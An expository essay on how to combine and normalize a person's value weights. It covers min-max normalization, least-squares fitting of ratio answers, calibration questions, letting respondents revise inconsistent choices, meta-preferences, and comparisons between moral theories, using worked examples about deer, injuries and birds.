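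A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested a different rule, under which an extra dollar has the same value on every theory. Armstrong replied that this reflects only the value a theory gives to small changes near the present situation. The commenter answered that most decisions are about small changes, but accepted that the rule could give absurd results for a theory that gives no value to money.

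### Ability and timing

In Armstrong's version of min-max normalization, a value gets 1 if the person does everything they can to promote it and 0 if they do everything they can to frustrate it. When he applied this to an example in population ethics, a reader asked how capable he took the person to be. An agent with unlimited power could fill the universe with happiness, while an ordinary human might control one eight-billionth of it. For someone who values total happiness, the range is therefore 8 billion times as wide with unlimited power. For a value with strongly diminishing returns, it might be 2 or 100 times as wide. The assumption about ability thus changes the relative weight of the two values by a factor of at least 80 million.

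Armstrong first replied that either assumption would work, then corrected himself and chose the range of outcomes the person could realistically achieve. The reader objected that two people who differed only in ability would then get different values. Armstrong answered that the range is supposed to include the full effect of the person's choices, so it is huge for someone about to program a powerful AI.

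That is a reasonable way to measure what is at stake for each value, but it doesn't measure how much the person cares. If a board member became head of a national wildlife agency and could affect a hundred times as many deer, each deer would count for a hundredth as much as before. Few people would say their values had changed this way when they took the job.

Timing causes a similar problem. Armstrong imagines one value that depends almost entirely on what the person does within the next day, after which no action can change it by more than a ten-billionth. Another value depends on whether the person repeats the same action every day for ten years. If the analyst waits two days to set the weights, the first value's range shrinks so much that its weight grows billions of times larger, even though the person can now barely affect that value.

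Armstrong would therefore normalize once and never repeat the calculation. The reader thought people would almost certainly regret weights fixed this way. Armstrong replied that the problem affects any formula that uses differences in expected future value, and that choosing an idealized moment in the past would still mean picking a moment. He claimed only that his method was better than the alternatives he knew of.

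### Fitting one set of weights to many answers

A matching question gives a ratio between two quantities, so the analyst can combine the answers without first choosing a unit for each value. Suppose the board also cares about birds, and a member says that one injury is as bad as losing 100 deer, one deer is worth 5 birds, and one injury is as bad as losing 2,000 birds. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that one injury is as bad as losing only 500 birds.

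Let $x_i$ be the logarithm of the value of one unit of good $i$. If answer $k$ says that one unit of $i$ is worth $r_k$ units of $j$, the best-fitting weights minimize

$$\sum_k\bigl(\ln r_k-[x_i-x_j]\bigr)^2$$

The direct answer about birds is four times what the other two imply. The best fit divides this disagreement equally among the three answers, changing each by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.59.

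| Comparison | Answer | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deer per injury | 100 | 159 |
| Birds per deer | 5 | 7.9 |
| Birds per injury | 2,000 | 1,260 |

The fitted weights are consistent, since 159 deer at 7.9 birds each come to about 1,260 birds.

Averaging the logarithms of the answers keeps the result from depending on whether the question asks for deer per injury or injuries per deer. If a member says 50 deer per injury one day and 200 the next, the ordinary average is 125. In injuries per deer, those answers are 0.02 and 0.005, which average to 0.0125, or 80 deer per injury. Averaging the logarithms gives 100 deer per injury both ways.

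The analyst has to set the weight of one good, such as 1 for a bird, but that choice can't affect a decision because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. Expanding the list of projects to include a reserve that saves 1,000 deer also has no effect, unless it changes the member's answers. This method is a clear improvement on min-max normalization in both respects.

The analyst has to assume how far each answer can be trusted. The calculation above gives all three equal weight. If the analyst gives the direct comparison of injuries with birds four times as much weight, the fitted value of an injury rises from 159 deer to 185. Repeating the questions can show which answers vary, and the analyst can reasonably give those less weight, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

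Scale neglect is one such steady error, and the fit doesn't remove it. If a member says 500 deer for 5 injuries and 500 again for 50, the answers imply 100 and 10 deer per injury, and the best single weight is 32. If the interviewer had asked about 500 injuries instead of 50, the best single weight would have been 10. To check for this, the analyst can let the matched number of deer, $q_D$, depend more flexibly on the number of injuries, $q_I$:

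$$\ln q_D=\alpha+\beta\ln q_I$$

A constant weight requires $\beta$ to be 1, but this member's answers give 0, so no constant weight describes them. The analyst still can't tell which answer to believe.

### Undoing the curve

If ratings follow the power function $R=a\,q^b$, an analyst can estimate each person's elasticity, $b$, from their ratings of several quantities of the same good, then reverse the compression by raising every rating to the power $1/b$. For example, if a respondent's ratings double whenever the quantity quadruples, $b$ is 0.5 and the analyst squares each rating.

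| Case | Rating | Rating per unit | Squared rating per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 400 deer | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Saving 1,600 deer | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Preventing 5 injuries | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Preventing 20 injuries | 100 | 5 | 500 |

The uncorrected ratings imply from 50 to 200 deer per injury, depending on which two cases the analyst compares. After the correction, every pair of cases gives 125.

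This works only if the respondent values every deer equally and the curve comes entirely from how they turn value into points, and behavior alone can't establish that.

The analyst also needs the elasticity to be the same for both goods, because otherwise reversing the curves would not give a single weight. Suppose the elasticity were 0.25 for deer, with 400 deer still rated 40. Preventing 5 injuries would then earn the same rating as saving 977 deer, or 195 deer per injury, while preventing 20 injuries would earn the same rating as saving 15,625 deer, or 781 per injury.

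*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur 2026) provides some independent evidence about how much of the curve comes from the rating scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10, then report the actual figures. If average height rises by about the same number of centimeters from each rating to the next, people are spacing the points evenly. Their measure of uneven spacing runs from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole range. It was about 0.14 for height and 0.17 to 0.24 for weight. In another exercise, people moved sliders to show how they had spaced the points when rating their life satisfaction, and the average was about 0.17.

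Even such mild unevenness can matter for value weights. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers and examined how they would change if the points were spaced differently. The direction of an effect usually stayed the same, but the relative size of two effects often changed. For example, the income needed to make up for unemployment varied substantially under plausible spacings. A value weight is also a ratio of two effects, so it is sensitive to spacing in the same way.

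An interviewer could use the height question to test whether the rating scale explains a person's flat answers about birds. This assumes that the person uses the scale the same way for both subjects. That is a large assumption, because adult heights vary by much less than a factor of two, while the numbers of birds differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Calibration questions

When several people's ratings conflict, some of the disagreement may come from how they use the rating scale. In 2004, Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon proposed a correction called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate their own situation and the situations of people described in short vignettes. If one respondent rates the person in a vignette 40 and another rates the same person 60, the analyst attributes the difference to scale use and adjusts the respondents' ratings of themselves.

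King and his coauthors assumed that people use the rating scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and that everyone understands a vignette the same way, apart from random error. The economist Angus Deaton doubted the second assumption in 2011, because people may differ in how well they can imagine someone else's situation.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to avoid such problems by adding pictures. They asked 3,358 people in the United States to rate nine images, for example by how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was, along with nine vignettes. These are calibration questions, meaning that the correct answer is the same for everyone. Each person's ratings turned out to be roughly a straight-line transformation of everyone else's:

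$$R_j=s_j+m_j\,R^{*}$$

Here $R^{*}$ is the rating an average respondent would give, $s_j$ is how far person $j$ shifts ratings up or down, and $m_j$ is how far that person stretches them. After estimating $s_j$ and $m_j$, the analyst can reverse the formula to put everyone's ratings on the average respondent's scale.

These habits seem fairly general. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use carries over from one topic to another. When they asked people again about seven weeks later, roughly half of the variation in shifting and nearly 90% of the variation in stretching had persisted. The adjustment also strengthened the relation between people's self-rated and actual height, which is good evidence that it removes some error.

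Stretching all of one person's ratings by the same factor doesn't change their value weights, but shifting them all by the same amount does. If a board member rates 400 deer at 40 and 5 injuries at 50, adding 20 points to both ratings lowers the weight from 100 deer per injury to 93. Calibration questions can help, but they measure each person's shift relative to the average respondent and don't identify that respondent's true zero.

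They also can't correct an error that everyone shares. If everyone's ratings barely rise with the number of birds, converting them to the average respondent's scale leaves them just as flat. To detect this, the interviewer would need calibration questions with known quantities, such as pictures of 20, 200 and 2,000 dots. The interviewer would also have to assume that people's ratings of birds and dots flatten in the same way.

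### Showing people their own conflicts

An interviewer can also show people the conflict and let them decide which answer was wrong. The board member whose answers implied both 500 and 2,000 birds per injury might decide that a deer is worth 20 birds, not 5, and keep the other two answers, whereas the least-squares fit would have changed all three.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this approach with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions described the same gamble in two ways, for example in stages and then with the stages combined into one set of probabilities. When a student's choices differed, the experimenters showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. The student could then change either choice, both or neither.

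Among the 237 students who returned two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible cases. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. People may revise their answers just because an experimenter draws attention to them, so the researchers also asked about pairs that were already consistent. Students revised 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs.

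Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball estimate that after students revised their choices, the variance of response errors fell by 70%, while average risk aversion showed no systematic change. This is encouraging for value weights, since an interviewer wants to remove mistakes without pushing the weight in a particular direction. But the students may still have been trying to appear consistent.

Another experiment let people reject the rule as well as the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people whether they wanted certain rules, or axioms, to make their choices between gambles for them. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People accepted such rules about 85% of the time, but accepted deliberately absurd opposites only about 10% of the time. When their own choices later broke a rule they had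 accepted, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

Later work suggests that the result depends on the rule. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data and found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. A new experiment with 451 people supported the finding for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

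Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and let people revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Among violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. However, they had picked gambles in which people might have a good reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret, so we can't infer from the 70% how often ordinary inconsistencies are intentional.

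None of these experiments involved value weights, but the evidence is most favorable for conflicts like the one in the example with deer, injuries and birds. An inconsistent chain of exchange rates is easy to recognize and closely resembles a violation of transitivity. But consistency doesn't require 200,000 birds to be worth 100 times as much as 2,000, so an interviewer who presents similar offers for the two as a contradiction is adding a moral claim.

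Revision also depends on the assumption that second thoughts are better evidence of what people value than first thoughts. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball explicitly assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors in reasoning. Most people would probably agree, at least when the interviewer has presented the conflict neutrally. But some people keep both answers, so the analyst still has no single weight for them.

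### Preferences about one's own preferences

People also have views about which of their preferences should count. Someone may want to be less swayed by cute animals, or to treat strangers' injuries as seriously as neighbors'. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and uses them to raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

The sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* has two preferences about its own preferences. It wants to treat eggs and cubes symmetrically, and it wants only its preferences about the sorting bins to matter. Armstrong applies the preference for symmetry by moving each pair of weights toward equality. In a simpler version, suppose a board member's weights are 8 for red deer and 4 for roe deer, and the member has a preference of strength 1 for counting the species equally. The weights become 7 and 5. A strength of 2 would make both 6.

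The robot's other meta-preference removes its dislike of objects moving along the conveyor belt, because that dislike is unrelated to the bins and weaker than the meta-preference. This also removes the strange positive values that Armstrong's default rule had given to some positions on the belt, so the robot's own standards correct an error that the outside rule had caused.

A meta-preference can apply to how the analyst combines the answers. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the robot wants each preference to lose weight in proportion to how much its answers vary. If a board member held the same view, that would help the analyst decide how much to trust matching answers that vary. But Armstrong has to decide how far this wish should override his standard procedure, so he gives the procedure a default weight, which he sets himself as the designer.

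The order of the steps can matter too. In Armstrong's population ethics example, a person gives a weight of 4 to total well-being, 2 to equality and 3 to having a simple moral theory. The person is persuaded by the mere addition argument, a case for preferring larger populations. The argument appeals to total well-being but not to equality, so Armstrong transfers two-thirds of the weight on simplicity, or 2 points, to total well-being. He notes that if he had combined the person's moral views before applying the argument, it would have failed and total well-being would have gained no weight. He also chose which arguments the person would hear, and he still used min-max normalization to put the moral views in common units.

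Some meta-preferences refer to themselves. Wanting a simple moral system is itself a simple preference, so it could keep strengthening itself, whereas wanting complex values is also a simple preference, so it could undermine itself. Armstrong avoids such loops by arranging preferences in levels and letting each preference affect only those at lower levels, but he leaves the loops as an unsolved problem.

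For scale neglect, the most useful meta-preference would be a considered wish that every bird should count equally. An analyst has to assume this to reverse a flat curve, but if the respondent holds the view, the assumption comes from the respondent instead. Even then, nearly flat ratings would be unusable, so the interviewer would still need to ask a matching question.

### Cases on which moral theories agree

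Philosophers have tried to compare whole moral theories using a method that resembles case-based elicitation. Andrew Sepielli rejects min-max normalization as arbitrary, asking why anyone should equalize the best and worst values instead of, say, the best and the average. In 2009 he proposed looking for cases that two theories rank alike. Suppose the theories disagree about eating meat but agree that the moral gap between murder and theft is 100 times the gap between theft and rudeness. An analyst can then give the gap between murder and theft the same size on both theories, which puts their other values in common units.

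Several philosophers think such comparisons are never or almost never possible. John Broome, for example, argues that each theory has its own units for the value of a change in population, and that these units may be incomparable. Sepielli's method has to assume that a gap has the same importance in each theory, which doesn't follow merely from the theories' agreement that it is 100 times another gap.

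A further problem is that theories may agree about too many cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by total well-being. In a world with one person, the average and the total are the same, so it seems natural to match the theories there. But the theories also rank outcomes in the same way, with gaps in the same proportions, at any other fixed population size.

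Suppose a policy would increase the population from 8 billion to 32 billion and cut average well-being from 1 to 0.5. Total well-being would rise by 8 billion. If the analyst matches the theories in a one-person world, a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being. Someone who is 99% confident in average utilitarianism and 1% confident in total utilitarianism should then support the policy, because a 1% chance of gaining 8 billion outweighs a 99% chance of losing 0.5. If the analyst matches them in a world of $10^{100}$ people, each unit of average well-being counts for $10^{100}$ units of total well-being, and the same person should oppose the policy.

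The total and average views behave like two values with different elasticities. When everyone's well-being rises by the same amount, the importance of the change is proportional to the population on the total view but doesn't depend on population on the average view. The exchange rate between the two views therefore depends on the size of the case, as it did with birds and injuries.

Agreement on an ordinary case can also let an extreme theory determine what someone should do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If the theories agree about the value of saving a life, avoiding a lie is worth as much as saving $10^{94}$ lives even after discounting for the second theory's low probability, so the person should almost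 never lie.

One reply is that more really is at stake according to some theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, so unequal influence needn't be a mistake. This is a fair defense of the result about lying, even if that result seems strange. But it doesn't help with the two forms of utilitarianism, where equally natural shared cases lead to opposite decisions.

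When the conflicting values come from one person, an interviewer can at least ask which comparison that person is most confident about and use it to set the units. The weight then comes from the person's own judgment, but only for quantities about as large as those in the comparison.
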